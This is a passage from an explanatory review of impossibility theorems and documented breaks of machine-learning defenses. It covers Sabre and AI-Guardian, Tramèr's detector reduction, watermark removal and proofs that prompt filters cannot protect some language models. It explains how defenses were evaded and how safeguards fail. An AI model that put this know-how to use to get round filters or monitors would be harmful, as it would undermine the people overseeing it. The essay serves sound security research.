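# Impossibility results that predicted breaks of machine learning safety defenses

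## What does it mean for a theorem to predict that a defense will break?

People attack machine learning systems. Spammers disguise advertisements to get past mail filters, and users word forbidden requests so that a chatbot will answer them. Researchers respond with defenses, which are methods that their designers claim will keep a system safe, private or traceable when someone attacks it. Other researchers then look for attacks on these defenses and usually find one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) reports that, in one large branch of the field, most papers proposing defenses "are quickly shown to be incorrect". A smaller group of theorists has published impossibility results, which prove that no defense of a given class can have a given property under stated assumptions. Some defenses have been broken after a theorem had apparently ruled them out.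 Whether the theorem predicted the break depends on its exact wording, its date and the defenses it covers.

### Defenses, threat models and breaks

A spam filter can illustrate the terms used here. Suppose an e-mail provider retrains its filter to catch advertisements that spammers have reworded, and announces that it now stops 95% of them. The retrained filter is the defense. The threat model is a description of what the attacker knows, can do and wants. In this case, the spammer knows how the filter works, can change any word but must keep the link, and wants the advertisement delivered. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defense. For example, the spammer might learn that this filter scores suspicious words, and respell them with look-alike letters. A break is a demonstrated attack, within the stated threat model, that removes most of the protection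 the designers claimed. The spammer has broken the filter if most of the respelled advertisements arrive.

Carlini and colleagues adopt Kerckhoffs' principle from computer security, under which designers should assume that an attacker knows everything about the defense except, at most, a small secret the designers can easily replace, such as a key. They also count an attack as a break only if it stays within the defense's stated threat model. If designers claim that a defense withstands changes of up to 1.5 in Euclidean distance, a successful attack under another measure of distance is useful research but not a break, because the claim doesn't cover it. Likewise, an advertisement hidden in a picture doesn't break a filter whose makers only claimed it would catch text.

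For images, the threat model usually comes down to a perturbation budget, written ε: the largest change to an input that the attacker may make, measured in a stated distance. Under a common choice of distance (ℓ∞), no pixel may change by more than ε. The standard score is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier f still gets right under the worst allowed change:

robust accuracy at ε = Pr[ f(x′) = y for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

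Here x is a random test input, y is its correct label and d is the distance. Robust accuracy is hard to measure mainly because it is defined over every x′, and nobody can check them all. Experimenters instead run the attacks they have and count the inputs on which none succeeds. The resulting figure can overstate the true robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower it. Random trials help little, because a system that fails one time in a billion has just under a 0.1% chance of failing in a million trials, as Carlini and colleagues calculate. A proof can cover every x′ at once, or every classifier that anyone might build, so a theorem can in principle predict a break before anyone finds the attack.

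### Information-theoretic results, computational results and reductions

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) groups several dozen such limits by mechanism: deduction, induction, indistinguishability, tradeoffs and intractability. A cruder grouping, by whom each theorem constrains, works better for predicting breaks.

An information-theoretic result applies to every defender, regardless of computing power or training method. The standard comes from cryptography, where Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that the one-time pad, a cipher, is secure against an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, cites a limit on defenders that Tsipras and colleagues proved to the same standard. For certain classification tasks, any classifier that is accurate on ordinary inputs must have at least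 a certain error rate on altered ones.

A computational result applies only to efficient defenders, usually those whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) describes an example from Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn in which a classifier must sort strings of bits into two classes. Strings in the first class are a 0 followed by the output of a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. Strings in the second class are a 1 followed by truly random bits. The classifier can solve the task perfectly by reading the first bit, but an attacker who can change one bit can always set that bit to 0. The classifier must then separate pseudorandom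 strings from random ones, which no efficient procedure can do without a secret "trapdoor" to the generator. A defender with unlimited time could still do it, because the generator has comparatively few possible outputs and the defender could check them all.

The argument assumes that factoring large numbers is hard, which nobody has proved, and it concerns a task that theorists built for the purpose. Degwekar and colleagues proved that any task with an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn would yield a one-way function, a basic cryptographic tool. They wrote that they would be very surprised if natural tasks such as image classification turned out to contain one. A computational impossibility result is therefore weak evidence about deployed image classifiers.

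The same authors distinguish five possible "worlds", extending a list from *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018). In the first, no robust classifier exists. In the second, one exists but takes too long to run. In the third, training one takes far more data than training an ordinary classifier. In the fourth, a modest amount of data is enough, but training takes an infeasible amount of computation. In the fifth, training a robust classifier is feasible, but nobody has found the right method yet. A long list of broken defenses is compatible with all five, so we can't conclude from the list alone that the next defense will fail.

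A reduction is a proof that solving one problem would also solve another, so that the first is at least nearly as hard. Tramèr's reduction concerns detectors, which may reject a suspicious input instead of labelling it. He showed that any detector robust at budget ε can be used to build a classifier robust at ε/2, which searches near each rejected input for one that the detector accepts. Tramèr offers the result as a "sanity check", since a reader who would doubt a claimed breakthrough in classification should doubt the equivalent claim about detection just as much. He did not prove that robust detectors are impossible. Information-theoretic limits on classifiers carry over to detectors, with a factor of two in the budget, but computational limits do not, because the classifier's search would take far too long for practical use.

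### How the quantifiers change the forecast

Most of these theorems combine "for every" with "there exists", and a reader who mixes them up gets the wrong forecast.

A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that marks text or images as machine-made. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that in every watermarking setting that meets its assumptions, an efficient attacker can remove the watermark without lowering the quality of the output. The same generic attack works against all such schemes, and the attacker doesn't need to know which one is in use. The theorem therefore also covers schemes that haven't been invented yet, provided they meet the assumptions.

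*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that there are language models no efficient prompt filter can protect. A prompt filter is a program that screens requests before they reach the model. The theorem doesn't predict that filters will fail for a particular chatbot unless someone shows that the chatbot resembles the model in the proof. Ball and colleagues concede that their model "may exhibit contrived behavior", but reply that weaknesses in cryptography that once looked artificial have later led to real thefts. If the assumption holds, the theorem does refute a vendor's claim that an efficient filter will protect every model without access to the model's internals.

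The narrowest prediction is that a single reported number cannot be true. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, raised this objection to Sabre, an image defense whose designers reported about 93% accuracy at an attack budget of ε = 0.5. With pixel values between 0 and 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every picture into the same grey rectangle, so no classifier can recover what the picture originally showed. It is therefore nearly certain that the evaluation contains a mistake, but this doesn't establish where the mistake is or whether the defense works at smaller budgets.

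Some of the most sweeping statements are rather weak as forecasts. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI and concludes that no robust guardrails exist to enforce a policy on a model's behavior. If "robust" means that nothing ever gets through, this means that at least one prompt defeats any given set of guardrails, which could be true even of guardrails that stop all but one attack in a billion. Brcic and Yampolskiy take a similar view of deductive impossibility theorems, which they say rule out 100% guarantees of security. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a more measured account for the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) argue that adversarial testing remains useful despite theoretical limits, because it can close off many routes of attack and make a successful attack require more effort or skill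 than would-be attackers have.

### Finding an attack and knowing that one exists

A proof that an attack exists for every defense may not show how to carry it out. By 2018 several groups had shown that for some idealised kinds of data, such as points from a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution, almost every input lies close to one that the classifier gets wrong. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018), Mahloujifar and Mahmoody turned an argument of this type into a procedure. For inputs whose n coordinates are statistically independent, an attacker running in polynomial time can raise the classifier's error from 1% to 99% by changing on the order of √n coordinates. A proof that supplies the attack is called constructive. The watermark proof is also constructive, which is why Zhang and colleagues could run its attack against real schemes.

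*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs a learning problem in which adversarial examples exist but an attacker with realistic computing power cannot find them. Each input carries a short digital signature, and the classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match. An attacker who alters the input therefore needs a new signature, which could be found by trying every possibility given unlimited time but cannot be forged with realistic computing power. In a second construction, the classifier must always choose between two labels. Its error under attack is almost zero against attackers with limited computing power and about one half, no better than guessing, against attackers with unlimited power. Ordinary encryption also relies on attackers having limited computing power. Any cipher that protects a long message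 with a short key can be broken in principle, yet people use such ciphers for banking. Garg and colleagues leave open whether anything similar could protect a practical image classifier.

### Five tests

A theorem predicts that a real defense will break only when combined with the claim that the defense satisfies the theorem's assumptions. That claim can be wrong even if the theorem is correct. Five questions help to judge the claim.

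The time from an impossibility result to the first break it covers is its lead time, which is negative if the break came first. Weather services use the term in much the same way. The American Meteorological Society's *alarm level* entry gives the example of a flood warning issued before the river reaches flood stage. When the confirming evidence was already in print, the "prediction" is a postdiction. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026), a set of theorems about programs that screen or rewrite prompts, has a table that pairs "our prediction" with "confirming evidence" from papers that were already published. That evidence may be good, but readers didn't have the theorems as a warning when those papers came out.

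A proof holds whatever its date, but the date still matters because theorists choose their assumptions, and a theorist who already knows which defenses fell can choose assumptions that imply those failures. Some philosophers doubt that dates matter even in empirical science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes John Maynard Keynes, who called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" and thought that hypotheses proposed in advance merely tend to have better independent grounds. In the dispute over preregistration, *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* likewise defends the view that valid inference doesn't require a plan recorded beforehand. But the encyclopedia also recounts a thought experiment by Patrick Maher in which one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites them and guesses the hundredth, while another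 names all hundred in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person's last guess more, and a theorem that preceded the attacks earns similar credit. *State of the field* discusses a scientist who deceives others about whether she predicted her data. The sense that this undercuts her results is hard to explain if the order of events doesn't matter. Where the dates are unclear, it is safer to presume that the theorist already knew about the breaks.

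A theorem predicts that a defense will break only if it covers that defense, and many theorems cover fewer defenses than their titles suggest. The main theorem of Ball and colleagues covers only prompt filters that run significantly faster than the model. Their further theorems, in other settings, cover slower prompt filters and filters that screen the model's answers, but all of these filters work from outside the model. None of the theorems covers a monitor that reads the model's internal activations, so the failure of such a monitor would not confirm them. Brcic and Yampolskiy found some of the theorems in their survey too specific, or too dependent on implicit assumptions, to apply widely.

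A theorem's prediction depends on whether its assumptions hold in practice. The watermark theorem assumes that small edits can lead from any acceptable answer to any other, a condition that *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) restates in terms of random walks on a graph. Only experiments can show whether real editing tools meet this condition. Theorists have begun to examine their own assumptions, and *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) follows its proofs with a discussion of whether weaker assumptions would favor the defender and how informative the formal models are. If an assumption fails in practice, the result can be a false alarm, in which people read the theory as forecasting a break that has not occurred. The proof may still be correct, and the label "false alarm" is provisional because the break may yet come.

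A better forecast also specifies how the defense will fail, or under what conditions, so that readers can compare the proof with the actual attack. For Sabre, the two have little in common. The grey-rectangle argument showed that the reported accuracy was wrong, but Carlini's first break consisted of correcting one line of the evaluation code, which the argument did not identify.

The hardest test is whether the theorem adds anything to the observation that most defenses fail. Forecasters measure this as skill, meaning accuracy relative to some simple reference forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers break 90 of 100 defenses. A pessimist who forecasts a break every time is right 90% of the time. The NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *Forecast Verification Glossary* defines a measure, the true skill statistic, that corrects for this:

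TSS = (AD − BC) / ((A + C)(B + D))

A is the number of hits, B the false alarms, C the breaks that the forecaster missed, and D the correct forecasts of survival. The pessimist has 90 hits and 10 false alarms, and scores zero, as any constant forecast does. If a theorem covers 50 of the defenses, all 50 fall, and a reader forecasts survival for the rest, the reader is right only 60% of the time but scores 0.56. Even that score understates the theorem's accuracy, because it counts missed breaks among defenses the theorem doesn't cover. Someone picking 50 defenses at random would pick only ones that fell about once in 1,700 tries. Real theorems seldom cover so many defenses. If one covers five and all five fall, a random pick of five would do as well 58% of the time.

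## Can a defense's claims be refuted before anyone attacks it?

Some published robustness figures contradict simple arithmetic, so a reader can reject them without running any code. The argument against Sabre is the shortest example. Every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the middle of the range, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 (ε = 0.5) can turn every image into the same grey square. With ten equally common classes, any label the classifier gives that square is right for one image in ten, and choosing labels at random does no better on average. Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 therefore cannot exceed 10% for any model, training data or defense.

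The grey square is an extreme case of a more general constraint. If an attacker can turn two images from different classes into the same third image, no classifier can be robust on both. At ε = 0.5, this is true of every pair of images. Most papers study much smaller values of ε, at which it is true of few or no pairs, so the constraint refutes very little.

### Sabre and AI-Guardian

Diallo and Patras published Sabre at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), a leading computer security conference. Sabre filters noise from each input and passes the result to a neural network trained on attacked images (adversarial training). Their graph for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, shows an accuracy far above 10% at ε = 0.5, which is impossible. Carlini (2024) put the value at over 60% in a blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P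 2024*. His paper gives a figure of about 93%, which the language model GPT-4 read off the graph.

The 2019 guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* had stated the bound five years earlier, explaining that "any image can be converted into a solid gray picture". GPT-4 identified the contradiction when Carlini gave it the guide's checklist and a screenshot of the Sabre paper and told it where to look.

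The Sabre paper contains a second impossible result. On a set of spoken commands, Diallo and Patras reported 83.57% accuracy without any attack and 95.68% under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that alters the input in small steps, each chosen to increase the classifier's error. An attacker can always leave the input alone, so robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. Diallo and Patras replied that unattacked recordings also contain noise, and that Sabre filters more strongly when it encounters more noise. That may well be how the filter behaves, but as Carlini pointed out, leaving the input alone would then be a stronger attack than any in the paper.

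The faulty line of evaluation code substituted a rough estimate for the gradient. The gradient measures how the classifier's error responds to a small change in each pixel, and attacks such as PGD follow it. Attackers use such an estimate when a defense contains steps with no usable gradient, but Sabre's filter had a usable one, so the estimate sent the attacks in bad directions. When Carlini removed the substitution, accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 fell below 5%, and to 0% when he ran the attack for 100 steps instead of 7. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it fell to 0% at ε = 8/255.

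Diallo and Patras then released three revised versions of the code, and Carlini attacked each with a similarly small edit. One version rounded the pixel values with a function whose gradient pointed away from successful attacks almost everywhere. Carlini's attack succeeded every time on CIFAR-10, though he tested it on a model he had trained himself. On MNIST, where this version turned every pixel black or white, the attack succeeded only 21% of the time, which is too little to count as a break. An earlier paper had reported a 13% success rate against the rounding alone, so the rest of Sabre seemed to contribute nothing. The next version rounded the values in a way that made the gradient zero, and it appeared to be 90% robust on CIFAR-10 until Carlini switched off the rounding while computing the attack. Against the last version, the attack at first raised accuracy to 100%. When Carlini reversed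 the direction of its steps, accuracy dropped to 4%.

Most of these breaks used perturbation budgets too small for the grey-square bound to apply, and ordinary adversarial training does achieve around 90% robust accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3. But the same code had produced all the numbers, so one impossible figure was a good reason to distrust the others. A reviewer who knew the bound could have asked for a new evaluation before the paper appeared.

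Diallo and Patras called the bound "theoretically sound" but replied that it doesn't guarantee that any attack method would find such perturbations. The proof includes an attack that requires no search, which is to submit a grey square, so their reply would be reasonable only if the proof were nonconstructive. Their other replies amount to a narrower claim. They had left attacks designed specifically against Sabre for future work, and they told Carlini privately that they meant Sabre to resist only the attacks in the paper. On that reading, the graph only shows how a few attacks performed, which no theorem contradicts. But the published paper had described Sabre as virtually as robust against adaptive attacks as against weak ones.

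The year before, the same conference had accepted a paper with even stranger claims about a defense called AI-Guardian, which Carlini attacked in 2023 with the help of a language model. According to Carlini, one of the paper's graphs shows attackers succeeding only about 30% of the time when they may change each pixel by up to 2.5. No pixel can change by more than 1, and changes of up to 1 are enough to turn any image into any other. Another graph shows the defense resisting an attacker who can overwrite the central 90% of the image, although almost every MNIST digit lies entirely within that area.

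### How a detector becomes a classifier

A detector can avoid the failure in the grey-square argument at ε = 0.5 by rejecting the square. Rejection doesn't help at ε = 1, because the attacker can replace a picture of a 7 with a genuine picture of a 1, and a detector that works on ordinary images will accept it and classify it as a 1. The option to reject therefore moves the point of certain failure from 0.5 to 1. Tramèr's reduction extends this factor of two to every perturbation budget.

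A detector f is robust at budget ε on an ordinary input x with correct label y if it meets two conditions. It must label x correctly, and for every altered input whose distance d from x is at most ε, it must either answer y or reject. The first condition excludes a detector that rejects everything.

Tramèr builds a classifier g out of f. If f accepts an input z, g outputs f's label for z. If f rejects z, g searches all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that f accepts, and outputs f's label for that input. If there is none, g guesses a label.

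To see why g is robust at ε/2, take any x on which f is robust at ε, and let the attacker pick any z within ε/2 of x. If f accepts z, its answer must be y, because z is also within ε of x. If f rejects z, the search is bound to find something, since x lies within ε/2 of z and f accepts x. The search may come across some other accepted input x′ before it reaches x, however, and the proof has to show that x′ gets the label y too. The triangle inequality states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so

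d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

This puts x′ within ε of x, where f either outputs y or rejects. Since f accepted x′, it output y. The classifier g is therefore correct for every z the attacker could have picked, and its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the detector's at ε. It also loses no accuracy on ordinary inputs, because it returns f's output whenever f doesn't reject.

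The search makes g useless in practice. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each of 32 × 32 pixels. If each number can change by up to four of the 255 brightness steps in either direction, there are 9^3072 candidates to check, a figure with more than 2,900 digits.

The idea comes from error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can detect or correct transmission errors. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as the codeword 000 and 1 as the codeword 111. A receiver who gets 011 knows there was an error. The receiver can detect any one or two errors, because it takes three to turn one codeword into the other. If there was at most one error, the receiver can correct it by choosing the nearest codeword, here 111. In general, a code that can detect some number of errors can correct half as many. In Tramèr's analogy, the ordinary images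 are codewords and the altered images are garbled messages, which g repairs by finding a nearby input that f accepts.

Conversely, a similar argument turns a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an input z whenever the classifier changes its answer anywhere within ε/2 of z. Suppose the attacker moves x to some z up to ε away. The midpoint is within ε/2 of both, and the classifier answers y there because it is robust around x. If the detector accepts z, the classifier must give the same answer at z as at the midpoint, which is y. Unlike g, this detector loses accuracy on ordinary inputs, since it rejects any that lie within ε/2 of a boundary between classes.

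Both proofs require a measure of change that behaves like a distance, which some threat models lack. One example is an attack with an adversarial patch, a sticker placed over part of a scene. If the budget limits the size of a single patch, two small patches in opposite corners add up to a change that no single patch within the budget could make, so the triangle inequality fails. Tramèr leaves patches as an open problem.

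### The fourteen detectors

Researchers have tested robust classifiers more severely than detectors, and they know fairly well how accurate the best classifiers are. The reduction lets a reader use that knowledge to judge a claim about detection. For example, Miller and colleagues published a detector in 2019 whose results amount to 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean budget of 2.9. The reduction would turn this detector into a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45. The best classifier available when Tramèr wrote had 30% robust accuracy at that budget. Either the detector could be turned into a classifier with more than double that accuracy, or the 75% figure was too high.

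Tramèr made this comparison for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier better than any then known, which led Tramèr to express "some doubts on the results' validity" in the abstract. An earlier workshop version from 2021 covered 13 detectors and flagged 11.

Few of the papers reported robust accuracy directly, so Tramèr usually had to work out a minimum from other figures. He added up the share of ordinary inputs that the detector wrongly rejects, the share of attacks that it misses and the classifier's ordinary error rate, and subtracted the total from 100%. For a detector by Raghuram and colleagues on CIFAR-10, this gives

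100% − (20% + 19% + 5%) = 56%

at a Euclidean budget of 4, while the best classifier reached 10% at a budget of 2. The sum can count the same image twice, so the designers' actual claim may have been stronger.

Some of the flags are much weaker than others. A detector by Yu and colleagues has an implied accuracy of 7%, compared with 5% for the best classifier, and one by Feinman and colleagues has 43%, compared with 36%. A modest improvement in classifiers would have removed both flags. Tramèr also chose the 14 detectors partly because their results were easy to convert, so they aren't a random sample of the field. Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as estimates of the worst case. Readers generally do the same, but this attributes to some designers a stronger claim than they had made.

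### Why a flag is not a refutation

A flagged claim could still be true, because the classifier it implies takes an impossible amount of computation. Human vision is presumably a highly robust classifier, since people easily recognise slightly altered photographs, so the existence of one would not be surprising. It is more surprising that anyone with the detector would also have explicit instructions for building such a classifier, with no more training data than the detector required. How suspicious we should be of the claim depends on whether unlimited computation, spent on each image after training, could make a classifier that robust.

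Nobody has proved that unlimited computing power wouldn't make robust classification easier, but Tramèr offers two pieces of evidence that it wouldn't. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for an artificial task with Gaussian data, a robust classifier needs more training data than an ordinary one no matter how much computing power is available. And adversarial training on CIFAR-10 already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so a lack of computation doesn't seem to be what limits its accuracy on new ones. Computation does help on some cryptographic tasks, such as those of Bubeck and colleagues and of Garg and colleagues, but Tramèr regards these as unnatural. The evidence is indirect, though it seems strong enough to shift the burden of proof. Tramèr asks only that anyone who claims a robust detector of adversarial examples also claim the breakthrough in classification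 that it implies, and expect the same scrutiny.

One of the flagged claims is close to a contradiction. Raghuram and colleagues reported results on MNIST that imply at least 74% robust accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of a different digit. In many cases, then, the attacker could submit a genuine picture of another digit, as in the example of the 7 and the 1. This shows that something is wrong with the evaluation, even without knowing how good the best classifiers are.

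Certified defenses are a useful check on the reduction because they come with a mathematical proof that no attack within the budget will succeed on a given input, so weak attacks can't exaggerate their figures. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues certified a classifier at 39% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255, and Sheikholeslami and colleagues certified a detector at 37% at twice that budget, 8/255. When both budgets are doubled, the figures are 33% and 32%. In both comparisons, the detector's accuracy is close to that of the classifier at half the budget, as the reduction's factor of two would suggest.

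In 2021 Tramèr took this match as support for the assumption that extra computation helps little. In the later version he is more cautious and concedes that the reduction means less for certified defenses, because unlimited computation clearly does help with certification. With it, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every input within the budget. The close match is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't test the assumption that the other flags depend on.

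### What happened to the detectors

Most of the known breaks came before the theorem. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detection methods, including those of Grosse and colleagues, Feinman and colleagues, and Hendrycks and Gimpel. Their attacks worked even when the attacker didn't know the detector's exact parameters.

Ma and colleagues proposed a detector that measures how an input lies relative to its neighbours. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that the detector misses adversarial examples that the classifier mislabels with high confidence, even if the attacker doesn't know about the detector. Ma and colleagues said they hadn't intended it as a defense, although they had argued that it was hard to evade.

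Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then circumvented thirteen more defenses, whose designers had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. These included detectors by Li et al., Yin et al., Yu et al. and Roth et al.

Seven of the 12 flagged detectors had therefore been broken before the reduction appeared in 2021, so it did not predict those breaks. Had it been known earlier, it "would have suggested that such a break was likely to happen", as Tramèr fairly writes.

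Tramèr did not flag two of the detectors. One of them, by Roth and colleagues, had already been broken, although its implied accuracy at ε = 8/255 was only 66%, well below the 79% of the best classifier at half that ε. The comparison only catches claims that exceed the record for classifiers, so a claim can pass it and still be false. The tests in 2017, 2018 and 2020 did not include the other unflagged detector, by Jha and colleagues, or the flagged detectors of Miller and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Ma and Liu.

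The table gives the claims and outcomes of these three re-evaluations. Two of the detectors, Raghuram and colleagues' and Ma and Liu's, have results on more than one dataset, and the table shows those for CIFAR-10. ℓ2 means Euclidean distance.

| Detector | Dataset | Budget ε | Accuracy claimed with detection, at least | Best classifier at ε/2 | Broken by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse et al. | MNIST | 0.5 (ℓ∞) | 98% | 94% | Carlini and Wagner |
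| Ma et al. | MNIST | 4.2 (ℓ2) | 99% | 72% | *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* |
| Feinman et al. | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (ℓ2) | 43% | 36% | Carlini and Wagner |
| Yin et al. | CIFAR-10 | 1.7 (ℓ2) | 90% | 66% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Li et al. | CIFAR-10 | 26/255 (ℓ∞) | 80% | 44% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Miller et al. | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (ℓ2) | 75% | 30% | not tested |
| Ma and Liu | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 (ℓ∞) | 96% | 85% | not tested |
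| Lee et al. | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (ℓ∞) | 81% | 59% | not tested |
| Raghuram et al. | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 (ℓ2) | 56% | 10% | not tested |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 (ℓ∞) | 76% | 30% | Carlini and Wagner |
| Yu et al. | ImageNet | 26/255 (ℓ∞) | 7% | 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Xu et al. | ImageNet | 1.0 (ℓ2) | 67% | 54% | not tested |
| Roth et al. (not flagged) | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (ℓ∞) | 66% | 79% | Tramèr and colleagues |
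| Jha et al. (not flagged) | ImageNet | 2/255 (ℓ∞) | 30% | 55% | not tested |

Later evidence on the detector of Lee and colleagues is mixed. The detector flags inputs whose internal features are far from those of normal images, as measured by the Mahalanobis distance. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) describes an adaptive attack that got 25.7% of previously detected examples past the detector, which still caught the rest.

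*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports an adaptive attack that cut the detection rate from 100% to 0%. The attacker needed to know only that a detector of this type was in use. But the attack used a different kind of adversarial example, with changes of around 12 in Euclidean distance. The claim in Tramèr's survey allows a change of up to 20/255 to each of the 3,072 numbers in an image, which is a Euclidean distance of about 4.3 at most. The attack is therefore outside the threat model and doesn't count as a break of that claim, although it looks bad for the method.

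In the clearest forecast, Tramèr wrote that stronger attacks could probably break JTLA, a detector that Raghuram and colleagues introduced in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020). JTLA runs statistical tests on a network's internal representations at several layers and combines the results. He made this forecast even though Raghuram and colleagues had evaluated JTLA against their own adaptive attack and the paper earned a long talk at a leading machine learning conference in 2021.

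It is unclear whether anyone has broken JTLA. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, 2022) presents an attack on detectors of this general type and cites JTLA as an example of adaptive evaluation, but the citation is not evidence that JTLA was broken. The MNIST figure is wrong in any case, for the reason given above. The forecast about how JTLA would fare against a strong attack at smaller budgets remains open.

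### Attempts to extend the reduction

Two of JTLA's designers, Raghuram and Jha, later co-wrote *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023), which adopts Tramèr's measure and reports more modest figures. Its defense is a practical version of the detector that Tramèr builds from a classifier. It rejects an input if a quick PGD search finds a nearby input with a different label. Against a combination of adaptive attacks, it achieved about 57% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. By the reduction, this implies a classifier with about 57% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's survey had 79% at that ε, so the reduction gives no reason to doubt the claim.

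Chen and colleagues object to Tramèr's measure because it counts every rejection of an altered input as a success for the defense. A self-driving car that rejects a slightly smudged speed-limit sign may have to call for human help. Their example is CCAT, an earlier detector that scores 75.5% on MNIST at ε = 0.4 by this measure. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the system can make CCAT reject 99.3% of the test images by changing each one by 0.02 or less.

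Their remedy is to count a rejection as an error if the change is smaller than some fraction α of the budget. They then generalize Tramèr's construction of a detector from a classifier, for tasks with two classes. With the best choice of how close to a class boundary the detector rejects, their bound implies that it needs a classifier robust at

ε′ = (1 + α)ε / 2

If rejecting an altered input is never penalized, α is 0 and the formula gives Tramèr's ε/2. If rejection is unpenalized only for alterations larger than half the budget, the classifier must be robust at 3ε/4. If rejection is always penalized, the classifier must be robust at ε, and the option to reject brings no guaranteed benefit. The factor of two is thus the most favourable case for detectors, and it shrinks as more rejections are penalized.

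Others have used the construction to build defenses. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) consider a defender who sees the whole batch of unlabeled, possibly altered test inputs before choosing a model. Suppose the two classes are far enough apart for some classifier to be robust at a budget of 2ε. Earlier theory guaranteed that a defender who sees the batch but can't reject inputs could handle attacks of size ε. Palumbo and colleagues raise this to 3ε by adding Tramèr's detector. However, their procedure may fail to find a suitable model even when one exists, which leaves a gap in the guarantee.

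A practical algorithm based on the same idea reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best classifier at that budget. This is consistent with the reduction, which applies to a detector that stays fixed while the attacker works. Even for a fixed detector, 73.9% would be below the 79% threshold for flagging a claim.

The main open problem in Tramèr's paper is whether an efficient reduction exists. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) compare detection, in which the defender flags inputs that the model gets wrong, with mitigation, in which the defender may also replace the model's answer with a better one. They prove that, for classification, either kind of defense can be efficiently converted into the other, with no limit on how far the attacker may change an input. To turn mitigation into detection,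 the defender flags an input if the replacement label differs from the model's original label.

This result is efficient, but it solves an easier problem than Tramèr's. Its definition of mitigation lets the defender flag an input and decline to answer, so a detector already qualifies. Tramèr's classifier needs an enormous search because it has to answer every time.

Gluch and Goldwasser also show that their equivalence fails for systems that generate text or other open-ended output. When a question has many good answers, two answers can differ without either being wrong. Under several cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task in which mitigation is possible but detection is not. Each question has a level of difficulty, and each valid answer is itself a harder question, so an attacker can feed the model its own answers until the questions are too hard for it. Encryption hides the difficulty,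 so no efficient detector can tell which questions are too hard, but a defender who collects a modest amount of fresh data after training can still answer them. The task is artificial, but the problem of comparing answers also arises in real systems. Tramèr's reduction therefore offers no ready benchmark for a chatbot, whose users can reword a request as much as they like and seldom ask questions with a single correct answer.

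## Did high-dimensional geometry foresee the failure of defenses against adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In 2018 four groups of theorists proved that, for certain kinds of data, every classifier (or every classifier that makes some mistakes) must have adversarial examples close to most of its inputs. If photographs were data of this kind, no defense for image classifiers could have worked, and attackers would eventually have broken every one. Later measurements indicate that photographs are not data of this kind, at least for alterations of the size that most defenses claim to withstand.

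### Concentration of measure

In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that isn't tiny. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure, and the surface of a sphere is the standard example.

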